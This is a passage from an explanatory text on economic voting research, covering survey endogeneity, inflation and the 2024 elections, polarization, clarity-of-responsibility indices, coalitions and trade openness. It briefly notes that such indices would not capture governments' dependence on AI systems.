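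The choice of control variables can matter more than the choice of statistical method. Duch and Stevenson compared estimates from separate models for each survey with estimates from a pooled model, using the same controls, and found a correlation of 0.81. When they used the same method with a short and a long list of controls, the correlation was 0.61. Most of the disagreement came from Australia, where the estimated economic vote was between 30 and 40 points with few controls. Adding respondents' feelings about the candidates for prime minister, or their positions on policy, cut it to between 5 and 10.

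They preferred the lower figures, which match those of other countries and fit earlier research on the importance of party leaders in Australia. But a control can also remove part of the effect under study. If a recession lowers voters' opinion of the prime minister, and they vote against the government for that reason, controlling for that opinion removes some of the economic vote from the estimate. Controlling for party loyalty causes a more serious version of the same problem.

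### When the vote comes first

The main objection to the survey method is that people may adjust their view of the economy to fit their politics. Supporters of the government may rate the economy highly because their party is in charge, and opponents may rate it poorly because theirs is not.

This could make the economic vote look large even if the economy changes no votes. Suppose half the electorate votes for the government and half against it, regardless of the economy. Among government voters, 70 per cent say the economy has got better and 30 per cent say it has got worse, while opposition voters answer the other way round. Then 70 per cent of the people who report an improvement vote for the government, compared with 30 per cent of those who report a decline. A researcher would find a 40-point gap even though the true effect is zero.

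Controlling for party loyalty would fix the problem in this example if loyalty never changed. But if voters become less attached to a party that presides over a slump, the control removes some of the economy's real effect on votes. A survey taken at one time can't show whether this has happened. Hansford and Gomez (2015) argue in *Reevaluating the Sociotropic Economic Voting Hypothesis* that such surveys cannot validly test whether views of the economy affect how people vote.

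Panel studies, which interview the same people several times, offer a better test because researchers can see whether people's views of the economy changed before or after their support for the government did. Evans and Pickup (2010), in *Reversing the Causal Arrow*, used an American panel covering the 2000–2004 presidential election cycle and concluded that political preferences influenced views of the economy, rather than the reverse. *Economic Perceptions, Presidential Approval, and Causality* likewise argues that approval of the president affects views of the economy more than those views affect approval. Its author expects the imbalance to shrink in bad times, when negative economic news is hard to avoid.

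Lewis-Beck, Nadeau and Elias (2008), in *Economics, Party, and the Vote*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, mainly from American panels but also from British and Canadian ones. Once they dealt with the order of cause and effect, economic perceptions had a larger impact than earlier work had suggested, and partisanship a smaller one. Lewis-Beck (2006), in *Does Economics Still Matter?*, had already criticized an earlier paper by Evans and Robert Andersen for its unusual measure of party popularity and its debatable causal assumptions. He thought that reverse causation, if there was any, more likely ran from economic perceptions to partisanship.

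One reason panels can support both sides is that interviews may be a year or two apart, while people can change their minds about the economy and the government in the same month. Researchers then have to make assumptions about what happened between interviews. Another reason is that survey answers are noisy. Party loyalty is fairly stable, so an old answer still predicts a person's politics, whereas an answer about last year's economy soon goes out of date. A model that uses old answers to predict new ones could therefore overstate the influence of politics. But a model that treats views of the economy as independent of politics rules out that influence from the start.

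Partisanship clearly seems to affect what people say about the economy, but it is much less clear how much this inflates the economic vote. Stevenson and Duch (2013), in *The meaning and use of subjective perceptions in studies of economic voting*, accept that the effect is conclusively established but think careful design can reduce the bias enough to make the surveys usable. Much of their own work depends on this method, but election results give their view some support. If opinions of the economy only reflected party loyalty, official growth figures would not predict changes in the national vote, but in at least some countries they do.

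### One economy and many opinions of it

Stevenson and Duch spend more time on a different criticism, by Wouter van der Brug, Cees van der Eijk and Mark Franklin. Because there is only one national economy at any time, respondents to the same survey who disagree about whether it has grown must be making errors or reading the question differently. On this view, a researcher who relates those differences to votes is studying noise, even if partisanship doesn't affect the answers.

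Stevenson and Duch reply that each voter sees only a small, haphazard selection of news about the economy, and that different voters see different selections. One might read about a factory closing and another about record exports. Both sanctioning and selection theories assume that voters respond to the outcomes they observe, so researchers should use differences in what voters observe to estimate how strongly the economy moves votes. In the sanctioning account, for example, the relationship between voters' opinions of the economy and their votes shows how much more they punish the incumbent as the results they see get worse.

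This is a good defence of the method as a description of voters, but it is less reassuring about accountability. A government has a reason to improve the real economy only if improvements change voters' opinions of the economy and those opinions then change their votes. Suppose a slump lowers the average opinion by 0.4 of a category, and each category is worth 5 points. The government loses 2 points. If friendly news coverage halves the fall in opinion, it loses only 1 point, even though a survey would still show an economic vote of 5 points per category. Survey estimates describe the second step, from opinions to votes, and only the comparison with official statistics covers both.

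### Inflation and the losses of 2024

Inflation is the most popular explanation for the incumbent losses of 2024. Michael Miller, a political scientist at George Washington University whom Nguyen interviewed that November, called it the most plausible theory so far. Nguyen also mentions immigration, climate change and the handling of the pandemic.

Incumbents in developed countries lost about 5 points more than the normal cost of ruling, which is roughly what Duch and Stevenson's average would predict if opinions of the economy fell by a whole category. So these losses could have happened without voters becoming less forgiving than they were in the 1980s and 1990s. But the comparison is rough, and there may be other causes. Prices had risen almost everywhere since the pandemic, but so had many other things. Because nearly every country had both inflation and a government that lost votes,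 comparing countries can't show how well a government would have done without inflation.

Studies covering longer periods generally find that incumbents do worse when inflation is high. Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, review these studies along with findings from the 2022 American congressional elections that fit the pattern less well. Mutz and Mansfield found that people with worse views of inflation were no more likely to abandon the Democrats. Baccini and Weymouth found that votes were related to perceptions of inflation but not to objective measures of people's exposure to it. Partisans who exaggerated or played down inflation to suit their side would produce this result.

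Aytaç and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with an experiment on 3,002 Americans in the last days before the 2024 presidential election. They asked a random group how much prices had risen over the past year, then asked for their opinion of the Biden–Harris administration. The others got the same questions in the opposite order. Nobody received new information, so a difference between the groups' opinions would show the effect of having inflation in mind.

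On a scale from 0 to 10, average approval of the administration was 4.7 among people who had not yet answered the inflation question and 4.2 among those who had. Average confidence in the Democrats' ability to manage the economy was 4.8 in the first group and 4.5 in the second. Both effects were somewhat smaller after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, and the effect on confidence was then only marginally significant.

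Reverse causation is unlikely to explain these results, because the experiment used random assignment. But the experiment changed how much people were thinking about inflation, not how much they had experienced, and it measured approval instead of votes. A half-point drop in approval could mean many lost votes or very few. Aytaç and colleagues acknowledge both limits, yet conclude that inflation played a "critical role" in the Democrats' defeat. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that inflation probably hurt the Democrats.

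They also found a larger effect where prices had risen faster. In the South Atlantic states, where prices had risen by over 22 per cent in four years, the question lowered approval by 0.56. In the Middle Atlantic states, where they had risen by about 19 per cent, it lowered approval by only 0.08. That is a surprisingly big difference for three percentage points of inflation, and some of it may have another cause, since the regions differ in many other ways.

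Inflation can also change which opposition party gains. Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024), in *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, studied 365 elections in 18 advanced economies since 1948. After inflation was 10 percentage points higher than expected, the vote share of extremist and populist parties rose by 15 per cent of their existing share. The Kiel Institute's *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections* puts the effect at 2.8 percentage points if real wage growth is below average, and 1.3 points if wages compensate for the higher prices.

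These figures don't show how much incumbents lose, since radical parties can also take votes from the mainstream opposition. They suggest that voters care about what their wages will buy, not only about prices. A regression that includes both inflation and real income growth could therefore give inflation a small coefficient even when inflation hurts the government badly, because the coefficient on real income would capture some of the damage.

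### Whether the economic vote is changing

Political scientists have had reasons to expect the economic vote both to grow and to shrink. As class and religion influence voters less, the economy and other short-term issues might matter more. But if globalization takes control of economic policy away from governments, voters might stop holding them responsible for the economy.

Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2019), in *A Changing Economic Vote in Western Europe?*, tested these predictions with both surveys and election results, focusing particularly on Denmark, Germany, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. They found neither trend, and the economic vote was stable over time. This is compatible with large swings between surveys, like those in Britain and Belgium. Using both kinds of data makes the finding more convincing, because partisan answers could distort the surveys but not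 the official statistics. However, the study predates the pandemic and the inflation that followed.

In the United States there is more evidence of decline, and the usual explanation is polarization. Voters who strongly dislike the other party have nowhere to go when their own does badly. Ellis and Ura (2025), in *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020*, test this by letting the effect of growth on the vote depend on how polarized the country is:

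effect of one point of growth = b + d × polarization

They find that b is positive and d is negative, which means that growth helps the incumbent party less as polarization rises. With 18 elections, though, it is difficult to separate the effect of polarization from that of anything else that has been increasing since the 1950s. ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting* describes work by Robert Embree, who partly avoids this problem by using differences between states. He finds that a state's economic growth has less effect on its presidential vote if the state is more polarized.

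Research on personal finances supports the same conclusion. Schaffner and Soler (2025), in *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era*, used American surveys from 2020 to 2024 and found that partisans remained largely loyal except when they were suffering most. In the experiment by Aytaç and colleagues, thinking about inflation lowered approval of the administration among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans. Republicans had little room to lower their ratings, since 63 per cent of those who had not yet answered the inflation question already gave the administration the lowest possible one, and most Republicans were never going to vote for it. Their lack of response is therefore not clear evidence of polarization.

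The 2024 election also shows how the choice of statistic can affect whether the economic vote seems to be declining. Ellis and Ura use growth and calculate that polarization helped Donald Trump, presumably because the Democrats got less credit for a growing economy than they would have if voters had been less polarized. But the same voters had lived through the highest inflation in forty years. A researcher who looked only at growth might conclude that they had ignored a good economy, even though their votes could also be read as punishment for rising prices.

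Even a real decline in the economic vote wouldn't necessarily give governments less reason to worry about the economy, because a smaller effect can still decide a close election, and recent American presidential elections have been close. Suppose a government leads by 10 points in a country where leads shift between elections with a standard deviation of 6 points. A slump that takes 6 points off the lead raises the government's chance of defeat from 5 to 25 per cent. In a more polarized country, where fewer people switch parties, the lead might be 2 points and the standard deviation 3, and the same slump might take only 3 points off the lead. It would still raise the government's chance of defeat from 25 to 63 per cent.

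## Adjusting for how clearly one party is responsible

The economic vote tends to be smaller where several parties share power. Someone who ignored this when comparing the Netherlands with Britain could mistake the effect of coalition government for voters' indifference to the economy. Researchers therefore score how easily voters can tell which party controls policy, and test whether the economy affects votes more where the score is higher.

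### Scoring two governments

The political scientists G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten introduced the best-known score in 1993, in their study of about 100 elections. *Divided We Fall* (2009), a later study of opposition parties that borrows the score, lists its five components:

- whether a coalition governs
- whether the government lacks a majority in parliament
- whether parties vote as a block in parliament
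- whether the opposition shares the chairs of parliamentary committees
- how strong the opposition is in the second chamber

All five affect how much of the government's policy is its own. For example, a minority government has to bargain over each budget, and an opposition that controls the second chamber can force changes to a bill and leave the government to take the blame.

Powell and Whitten found that voters held governing parties accountable for the economy only where responsibility was clear, which could explain why earlier studies had produced contradictory results.

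A simplified version of the score, which isn't Powell and Whitten's own scale, gives one point for each feature that makes responsibility clearer. Here it is for the governments that faced voters in Britain in July 2024 and Germany in February 2025:

| Feature | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| One party governs | 1 | 0 |
| The government has a majority | 1 | 0 |
| Governing parties vote as a block | 1 | 1 |
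| The opposition has little power in committees | 1 | 0 |
| The opposition cannot block bills in the second chamber | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 |

Several of these points are debatable. An analyst who checked only whether the opposition held any committee chairs would give Britain 4, because opposition members chair some committees in the House of Commons. But those committees examine the work of ministries and do not amend bills. The German government had a majority until the Free Democrats left it in November 2024, so it would have scored 2 for most of its term. Equal weights also imply that losing a majority blurs responsibility no more than sharing committee chairs does, which seems unlikely.

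### Entering the score in the equation

To find out whether clarity changes the economic vote, a researcher multiplies the score by the economic variable and includes the product in the regression:

change in vote share = a + bU + cC + dUC

Here U is the rise in unemployment and C is the clarity score. Each extra point of unemployment changes the government's vote share by b + dC points. If b is −0.1 and d is −0.2 (made-up values), each extra point reduces the vote share of a government with Britain's score by 1.1 points and that of one with Germany's score by 0.3.

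The term cC allows for governments with high scores doing better or worse at elections whatever happens to unemployment. Without it, d could include some of that difference, which would then look like an effect of the economy.

*Divided We Fall* applies a model of this kind to the Irish election of 1987. Unemployment was 16.8 per cent, and Ireland's clarity score was 2.6, compared with a maximum of 3.3 in the data. Each point of unemployment reduced the government's vote by an estimated 0.56 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.87. Multiplying 0.56 by 16.8 gives a loss of 9.4 points, compared with an actual loss of 15.1.

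That calculation compares Ireland with a country that has no unemployment. At a rate of 8 per cent, the same method would still attribute a loss of 4.5 points to unemployment, so Ireland's unusually high rate explains a further loss of about 5 points.

The Irish case also shows how a clarity score can mislead when it describes a country rather than a particular government. Powell and Whitten put Ireland in their high-clarity group, based partly on how often coalitions form there. But voters in the 1987 election were judging a coalition. Fine Gael and Labour had governed together from 1982 until Labour left a few weeks before the election, and the 15.1-point loss is their combined total.

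### The dispute over coalitions

Royed, Leyden and Borrelli (2000), in *Is 'Clarity of Responsibility' Important for Economic Voting?*, challenged Powell and Whitten's finding. They first repeated the original analysis as closely as they could, then tried other economic indicators, vote measures and versions of the model, and added more recent elections. According to Duch and Stevenson, Royed and colleagues found little support for the clarity argument and claimed that the economic vote was higher for coalitions than for single-party governments.

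Comparing coalitions with single-party governments tests only one component of the index. A single party without a majority, facing strong committees and a hostile second chamber, may control less policy than two disciplined parties with a comfortable majority. But coalition government is the component most obviously connected to blame, so a result opposite to the one predicted is a serious problem for the theory.

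Whitten and Harvey Palmer replied in the *British Journal of Political Science* in January 2003 with *Questionable analyses with no theoretical innovation*, and the exchange became bad-tempered. In a second piece, they contrasted "data mining" with hypotheses derived from theory. Their opponents answered with *Seeing through the smoke and mirrors* (2003) and then with *More Smoke, No Substance* (2003), which accuses Palmer and Whitten of distracting readers from the main issue, whether there was solid evidence that clarity matters.

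The complaint about data mining has some merit. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of relationships that do not exist has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one result that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Someone who tries enough versions of a model will also probably find one in which a real effect disappears, particularly with only about 100 elections. Theory can narrow the choice by giving a reason to examine clarity of responsibility. But it doesn't determine whether to use growth or unemployment, or whether to score clarity by country or by government, and a result that depends on those choices isn't very reliable.

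In 2005, Duch and Stevenson called Palmer and Whitten's reply a rigorous rebuttal. Three years later, in *The Economic Vote*, they were less confident about this kind of evidence and called the support for clarity of responsibility in election results "fragile". That description seems about right for the cross-national studies.

Studies of a single country avoid some of the difficulty, because they compare governments that faced the same electorate and much the same party traditions. *Economic Voting Under Single-Party and Coalition Governments* (2017) covers 31 parliamentary and local elections in Turkey between 1950 and 2015, and finds that voters held coalitions less responsible for the economy than single-party governments. This supports Powell and Whitten on the point Royed and colleagues disputed. However, Turkey's coalitions were concentrated in certain decades, which also differed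 from the others in other ways.

### Why splitting the sample can mislead

Much of the evidence that clarity of responsibility matters comes from dividing elections into high-clarity and low-clarity groups and estimating the economic vote separately in each. A statistically significant effect of the economy in the first group but not in the second does not by itself show that clarity matters.

Suppose a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the government's vote share by 0.5 points in the high-clarity group, with a margin of error of 0.4, and by 0.3 points in the low-clarity group, with a margin of error of 0.5. Only the high-clarity effect is statistically significant. But the difference between the two effects is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.64, so the data are quite compatible with the economy having the same effect in both groups.

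*Divided We Fall* has this problem in its treatment of the opposition. It sensibly argues that voters angry with the government need an alternative, and that one large opposition party is a more credible alternative government than five small ones. It measures fragmentation with the effective number of opposition parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of their shares of opposition seats. Two parties count as 2 if they have equal shares and as 1.47 if they split the seats 80 to 20. Across 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies between 1965 and 1997, the number ranged from 1 to 6.7.

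In the high-clarity countries, unemployment had a significant effect on the government's vote when there were fewer than about 2.5 effective opposition parties, and no significant effect when there were more. The study treats this as strong support for its argument, but its coefficients imply that an additional point of unemployment reduced the government's vote by 0.50 points when there were two opposition parties and by 0.67 points when there were four. The estimated effect therefore grows slightly as the opposition fragments, the opposite of what the argument predicts. It stops being significant because the margin of error grows from about 0.3 to 1.1. A model combining all the countries also shows significant effects mainly where clarity is high and the opposition is united, but finding significance in some conditions and not others is again weak evidence that the effects differ.

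Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, make the same objection to split samples in the wider literature. When they analysed high-clarity and low-clarity elections separately, they found some signs that the effect of economic growth on the incumbent's vote differed between the two groups. When they analysed a large pool of elections together, with one index for institutional rules and another for the distribution of power, neither index significantly changed the effect of growth.

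This is probably the most damaging result for the clarity argument, because it comes from a better test than the one that made the argument popular. Clarity may still matter, since an interaction is much harder to estimate than an average effect, so the test could easily miss a real difference of moderate size. But a researcher who has only election results should be wary of adjusting for clarity as if the size of the adjustment were known.

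### Governments that change under the same constitution

A score based on long-standing institutions cannot explain large swings in one country's economic vote, such as the decline in Britain between the 1980s and the 1990s.

In *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002) built an index of clarity of responsibility that combined long-term institutional features with medium-term and short-term ones, so that a country's score could change from one government to the next. They tested the index on surveys from eight European countries over 16 years and found a strong relationship between clarity and the economic vote. They measured the economy by aggregating respondents' opinions of it rather than using each respondent's own opinion. This is useful because opposite exaggerations by the government's supporters and opponents partly cancel out in an average.

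In their data, responsibility tended to be clearest in majoritarian systems, where one party usually wins outright. They point out that this clarity conflicts with consensual democracy, whose advocates want governments to share power with their rivals. A reform that gives more voters a say in government, such as proportional representation, may also make it harder for voters to punish the government.

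Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of responsibility*, measured institutional clarity and government clarity separately instead of adding them together. Institutional clarity depends on how far the constitution divides power within the national government and between levels of government. Government clarity depends on how cohesive the current government is. Using surveys from 27 European countries, they found that voters punished and rewarded governments more for the economy and public services when there was an identifiable, cohesive incumbent, but that formal institutions had no direct effect.

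This finding concerns only the direct effect of electoral rules, which also help determine whether one party or four will govern. If proportional representation leads to coalitions, and coalitions weaken the economic vote, an analysis that holds the government's cohesion constant will hide the electoral system's contribution. The practical lesson for comparing elections is to score the government that is standing for re-election. The finding is less reassuring for someone designing a constitution, because the choice of electoral rules may still weaken the economic vote indirectly.

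*A research note on accountability and institutional clarity*, by contrast, finds that the link between satisfaction with the economy and support for governing parties depends on how power is divided both within the national government and between levels of government. A voter in a federal state may reasonably wonder whether the regional government is to blame for a poor local economy, even if a single party runs the national government.

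Cohesion may also be less helpful to voters than Hobolt and colleagues suggest. *When Marriage Gets Hard*, a study of conflict between coalition partners, finds that open disagreement increases punishment for a poor economy because voters can see what each party did. Partners who share responsibility are then punished equally. When a coalition keeps its arguments private, voters' opinions of the economy have little effect on how they vote, and the prime minister's party suffers slightly more than the others.

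The two studies could both be right if a united single party gives voters an obvious party to hold responsible and a quarrelling coalition gives them information about who is responsible, while a quiet coalition gives them neither. Germany's three-party coalition quarrelled in public until it collapsed. At the 2025 election the Social Democrats lost about 9 percentage points, the Free Democrats 7 and the Greens 3. Voters don't seem to have punished the three parties equally, although these losses had many causes besides the economy.

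### What voters can learn from a coalition's record

Powell and Whitten think coalitions weaken the economic vote by confusing voters about whom to blame. In Duch and Stevenson's selection model, coalitions can weaken it even when voters aren't confused, because shared power makes the economy a weaker signal of each party's competence.

Suppose each party is equally likely to be good or bad at managing the economy, and the chance of a slump is 30 per cent when a good party governs alone and 70 per cent when a bad one does. After a slump, voters should lower their estimate of the chance that the governing party is good from 50 to 30 per cent.

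Now suppose two parties share power equally. The chance of a slump is 30 per cent if both are good, 50 per cent if only one is, and 70 per cent if neither is. Voters who see a slump should lower their estimate that each party is good only to 40 per cent, because the other party may have caused it. Their opinion of each party moves half as far, and no further information about how the ministries are divided would change that.

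To test the theory, Duch and Stevenson measured how far a government is from an equal division of power among all the parties in the election. Their measure, concentration of authority, is equivalent to

A = √[(Σk² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where k is each party's share of cabinet posts and n is the number of parties. It is 1 if one party holds every post and 0 if all the parties hold equal numbers. In a five-party system, a coalition that divides the posts 60 to 40 scores 0.63, and one that divides them 50, 30 and 20 scores 0.47.

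They then related this score to the economic votes that they had estimated from surveys. The result, in percentage points, was

economic vote = 2 − 8.1A

with a margin of error of about 4.5 on the coefficient of 8.1. The predicted economic vote is about −6 points for a party governing alone, −3 for the leading party in the 60–40 coalition and −2 for the leading party in the three-party coalition. The relationship was almost as strong when they left out single-party governments, so it does not depend only on the contrast between coalitions and parties governing alone.

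This allows a rough adjustment. If a country moves from single-party government to the three-party coalition in the example, its economic vote should shrink by about 4 points. A researcher who saw a fall of that size could explain it without assuming that voters had stopped caring about the economy or that the government had lost control of it.

The method is rough, though. Concentration of authority explained about 5 per cent of the variation in the economic vote between surveys. Part of the rest is sampling error, which no political variable could explain. In a pooled model that separates out that error, adding the score reduced the unexplained variation in the effect of a worsening economy by about 45 per cent, but in the effect of an improving economy by only about 10 per cent. The score also counts only cabinet posts. When Norway's Centre Party left the government in January 2025, concentration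 of authority rose to 1, although Labour was left governing alone with well under a third of the seats in parliament.

The two explanations predict different behavior from well-informed voters. If coalitions weaken the economic vote by causing confusion, people who follow politics closely should punish a coalition nearly as much as they would a single party. If the weaker signal is the reason, they should still punish it less. The finding that conflict between partners increases punishment fits the confusion account better, since voters can learn from the conflict who did what. But public quarrels may also make a government look incompetent, and voters in a selection model would punish that too.

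Voters probably do not make the full calculation in either case. Duch and Stevenson (2013) argue that voters use rules of thumb to judge responsibility from seats and cabinet positions, such as holding the largest party, or whoever has the power to make proposals, more responsible. A finance minister from a small party could then escape blame for a budget that was mostly the minister's own work.

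How worrying a low economic vote is depends on which explanation is right. Confused voters are making mistakes that better reporting might correct. Voters who discount a weak signal are judging parties as well as the evidence allows, and urging them to punish coalitions harder would only make them vote out competent parties more often. In both cases, a party in a coalition gains fewer votes from managing the economy well than it would if it governed alone, so it has less reason to try.

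### Presidents in Latin America

Most of the index's components assume a European-style parliamentary system, in which the government needs the votes of members of parliament to survive. A president with a fixed term stays in office even if the governing coalition breaks up, and voters can see one person at the head of the executive whatever is happening in the legislature.

Valdini and Lewis-Beck (2018), in *Economic Voting in Latin America*, studied presidential elections in 18 countries and found that the European idea of clarity was a poor guide to the economic vote there. Other institutional features had a powerful effect: whether presidential and legislative elections take place together, whether the president faces a term limit and whether there is a second round. They suggest that research on the region should focus more on individual leaders and the limits on them, and less on their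 parties.

When term limits bar a president from running again, voters who want to punish the government have to vote against a successor, who may have had no part in economic policy and may even have campaigned against the president's record. A European index would give that election the same score as one in which the president was running again. It would also lower the clarity score if the president lacked a majority in congress, even where voters regard the economy as the president's job.

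Before using a clarity-of-responsibility score in a new region, a researcher should check that its components affect the economic vote there. A low score for a Latin American government, for example, may be a poor measure of whether voters know whom to blame.

### Power that has no place in the index

Every component of Powell and Whitten's index concerns political parties or the institutions of the state. Later versions add the cohesion of the government and the powers of regional authorities. None of these components measures power held by companies, creditors, foreign governments or automated systems.

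The clarity index doesn't measure how much control a government has over economic policy. Powell and Whitten place Greece in the high-clarity group. The socialist party PASOK won a majority there in October 2009 and governed alone. In May 2010 it accepted loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund, on conditions that covered taxes, public-sector pay and pensions. The index correctly identifies PASOK as the party in charge of the government, but the clarity score was the same before and after the agreement, because one disciplined party still held a majority and there was no second chamber.

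Edwards, Tillman and de Vries (2010), in *Clarity of Responsibility Beyond the Pocketbook*, extended the clarity argument to European integration. Using the 2004 European Election Study, they found that voters rewarded or punished governments over integration more strongly where domestic responsibility was clear. But they measured only domestic clarity, and national governments negotiate European policy with other governments and the EU's institutions. A voter who knows which party runs the country may still not know who was responsible for a particular decision in Brussels.

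The omission could also distort estimates of the index's own effect. Five of the seven countries in Powell and Whitten's low-clarity group now use the euro (Belgium, Finland, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands), compared with four of the ten in the high-clarity group. If voters in euro countries blame their governments less because the European Central Bank sets interest rates, a researcher running a regression on recent elections could wrongly attribute part of that difference to coalitions. Comparing different governments in the same country can reduce this problem, as long as the outside constraints did not change at the same time.

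The index would omit AI systems for the same reason. Suppose a party with a large majority relied on AI systems to draft its laws and run its tax and benefit offices, as in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The party would still score 5 on the simplified scale, even if ministers could no longer explain or alter much of what the state did. Adding a sixth component for this kind of power would be difficult. Official records show which party holds each ministry, but no comparable record shows how far a minister's decisions depend on a supplier's software, a creditor's conditions or a company's threat to invest elsewhere.

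## Testing whether voters discount results set by world markets

Voters may have a rough idea of how much of their country's economic performance lies outside the government's control, although no official record shows this. If they do, growth and unemployment should affect their votes less where foreign markets have more influence over both. Most tests of this prediction use trade figures to measure foreign influence, and their results conflict.

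### The weight on economic results

Duch and Stevenson's selection model, in which voters treat unexpected growth as an imperfect signal of competence, makes the prediction precise. In simplified form,

unexpected growth = competence + exogenous shock

Competence here means the government's contribution to growth, compared with that of an average government. An exogenous shock is a change in the economy that the government did not cause, such as a fall in foreign demand for the country's exports. Voters' best estimate of the government's part in the total is

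estimated competence = w × unexpected growth

w = C / (C + X)

where C is the variance of competence and X is the variance of exogenous shocks. (Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean.) The weight w is the slope of the line that best predicts competence from growth, which equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of growth. Because shocks have nothing to do with competence, the covariance is just C, and the variance of growth is C + X.

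If both variances are 1, the weight is 0.5. A voter who sees growth 2 points above expectations credits the government with 1 point and attributes the other to luck. If exogenous variance rises to 3, the weight falls to 0.25, and the voter credits the government with only half a point. If the economic vote is proportional to the weight, it would fall from 5 points to 2.5.

The weight would fall just as far if shocks stayed the same but governments came to differ less from one another, perhaps because markets pushed them all into similar policies:

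| Case | Competence variance | Exogenous variance | Weight | Economic vote | Standard deviation of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 points | 1.4 points |
| Larger shocks | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| More similar governments | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |

The economic vote can shrink because shocks are larger or because governments are more similar, and its size alone doesn't show which. Larger shocks make it harder for voters to pick the better government, though the choice matters as much as before. If governments are more similar, it matters less who wins. Growth becomes more volatile with larger shocks and steadier with more similar governments, so volatility is worth checking whenever the economic vote shrinks.

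The formula assumes that voters anticipate the government's ordinary economic policy and so learn only from surprises. It also assumes that exogenous shocks average zero and that competence lasts, since otherwise past growth would not help predict growth in the next term. If voters also respond to the economy for other reasons, such as anger, the economic vote may not be proportional to the weight.

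The most demanding assumption is that voters know both variances, meaning how much competence and shocks each tend to vary. Hamilton (2012) states this assumption explicitly in *Elections, Context, and Institutions*, an Oxford thesis that extends the model. Voters can learn only the sum of the two variances from growth figures. If the total is 4, competence could account for 1 and shocks for 3, or the reverse, and the correct weight would be 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. To separate the two variances, voters would have to compare growth under different governments, or in other countries that suffered the same shocks.

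Hardly any voters use statistics to discount results set by world markets. But in *Political Control of the Economy*, a chapter of their 2008 book, Duch and Stevenson say their evidence suggests voters understand how much global factors influence the domestic economy. That is much less than knowing two variances, but it might be enough for voters to discount somewhat in the right direction.

Sanctioning models can lead to the same prediction. Hamilton cites work by the economist Douglas Hibbs in which voters punish governments less as factors beyond the government's control account for more of the economic results. A weaker economic vote in open economies therefore wouldn't be evidence for selection over sanctioning.

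### Decision makers who do not depend on elections

Duch and Stevenson divide everyone whose decisions affect the economy into two groups. Electorally dependent decision makers are the national government and the officials who answer to it. The second group, in the definition Hamilton quotes, is "everyone else, whose decisions might impact the economy", including firms, interest groups, entrenched bureaucrats, foreign leaders and the World Trade Organization. In *A Contextual Theory of Rational Retrospective Economic Voting*, the theoretical part of their book, they argue that the competence signal weakens as the second group makes a larger share of the decisions.

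Global firms belong to the second group because a country's voters cannot dismiss their managers. If a carmaker closes a factory because sales have fallen abroad, unemployment rises as it might after a bad budget, but voters learn little from this about the finance minister. The second group also includes local bakeries and foreign presidents, who are elected by a different country's voters.

A firm's size matters because it affects exogenous variance. Suppose 100 independent firms each produce 1 per cent of a country's output, and each firm's output varies with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. Their good and bad years mostly cancel out, so together they move national output by a standard deviation of only 1 per cent. One equally volatile firm that produces 20 per cent of national output moves it by a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Counting decision makers, or even decisions, would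 therefore be a poor way to estimate the weight.

Ireland is an extreme example. Its official GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because a few multinational companies moved assets such as patents there. The two governing parties lost about 23 points at the election of February 2016, before the statistics office published that figure. A researcher who put the published growth rate into a regression would conclude that Irish voters had punished their government for a boom, although most voters had seen no growth on that scale.

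The two groups are also harder to separate in practice than in the model. A government that attracts foreign firms with low taxes or good schools deserves some credit for the jobs those firms create, and some blame if it has made the country dependent on a few of them. A firm's decision can therefore be partly an exogenous shock and partly evidence of the government's competence.

Since nobody has a complete record of who makes which economic decisions, researchers use indirect measures. Hamilton uses the size of the public sector, the density of regulation and the coordination of public policy. Studies of elections mostly use trade, measured as exports plus imports as a percentage of GDP.

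### Weaker economic voting in open economies

Timothy Hellwig published one of the first tests, *Interdependence, government constraints, and economic voting* (2001). Using survey data, he found that exposure to the world economy reduced the effect of domestic economic conditions on support for governments, by amounts that varied between occupations. Chiozza and Manzetti report in *Perceptions of Competence and the European Economic Crisis* (2015) that politically sophisticated respondents gave poor economic results less weight. This fits the theory well, since voters need some knowledge of what the government controls to discount what it doesn't.

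However, Duch and Stevenson point out that Hellwig's data covered only nine election studies. Surveying thousands of respondents makes the estimate of each country's economic vote more precise, but openness is the same for everyone in a country at a given election, so there are only nine cases to compare. With nine cases, a correlation must be at least about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and one unusual election could easily produce or remove it.

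Hellwig and David Samuels used far more elections, from 75 countries over 27 years, in *Voting in open economies* (2007). They tested two competing hypotheses and found support for the one they call government constraint. The more exposed a country was to the world economy, the weaker the connection between economic performance and support for the incumbent. Duch and Stevenson also found that economic voting was weaker where exposure to trade was greater in *The Global Economy, Competency, and the Economic Vote* (2010).

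Hellwig and Samuels found that capital flows mattered less than trade, as Park (2023) notes in *How does economic openness affect the relative economic voting?* This does not fit the constraint explanation well. People think governments have lost room to manoeuvre in large part because investors can move their money abroad. If that loss explained the weaker economic vote, capital flows should have mattered at least as much as trade. Trade may have a larger effect because it exposes a country to more shocks, or because voters hear more about it.

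Open economies also differ from closed ones in other ways that affect the economic vote. Small countries trade more, and many of the small, open democracies of Europe have coalition governments, which tend to weaken the economic vote regardless of trade. Park cites work by David Cameron and Dani Rodrik showing that the countries most dependent on trade have had the biggest governments and the most generous social programmes. A worker with good unemployment benefits has less to lose in a slump and may punish the government less for it, whoever caused it.

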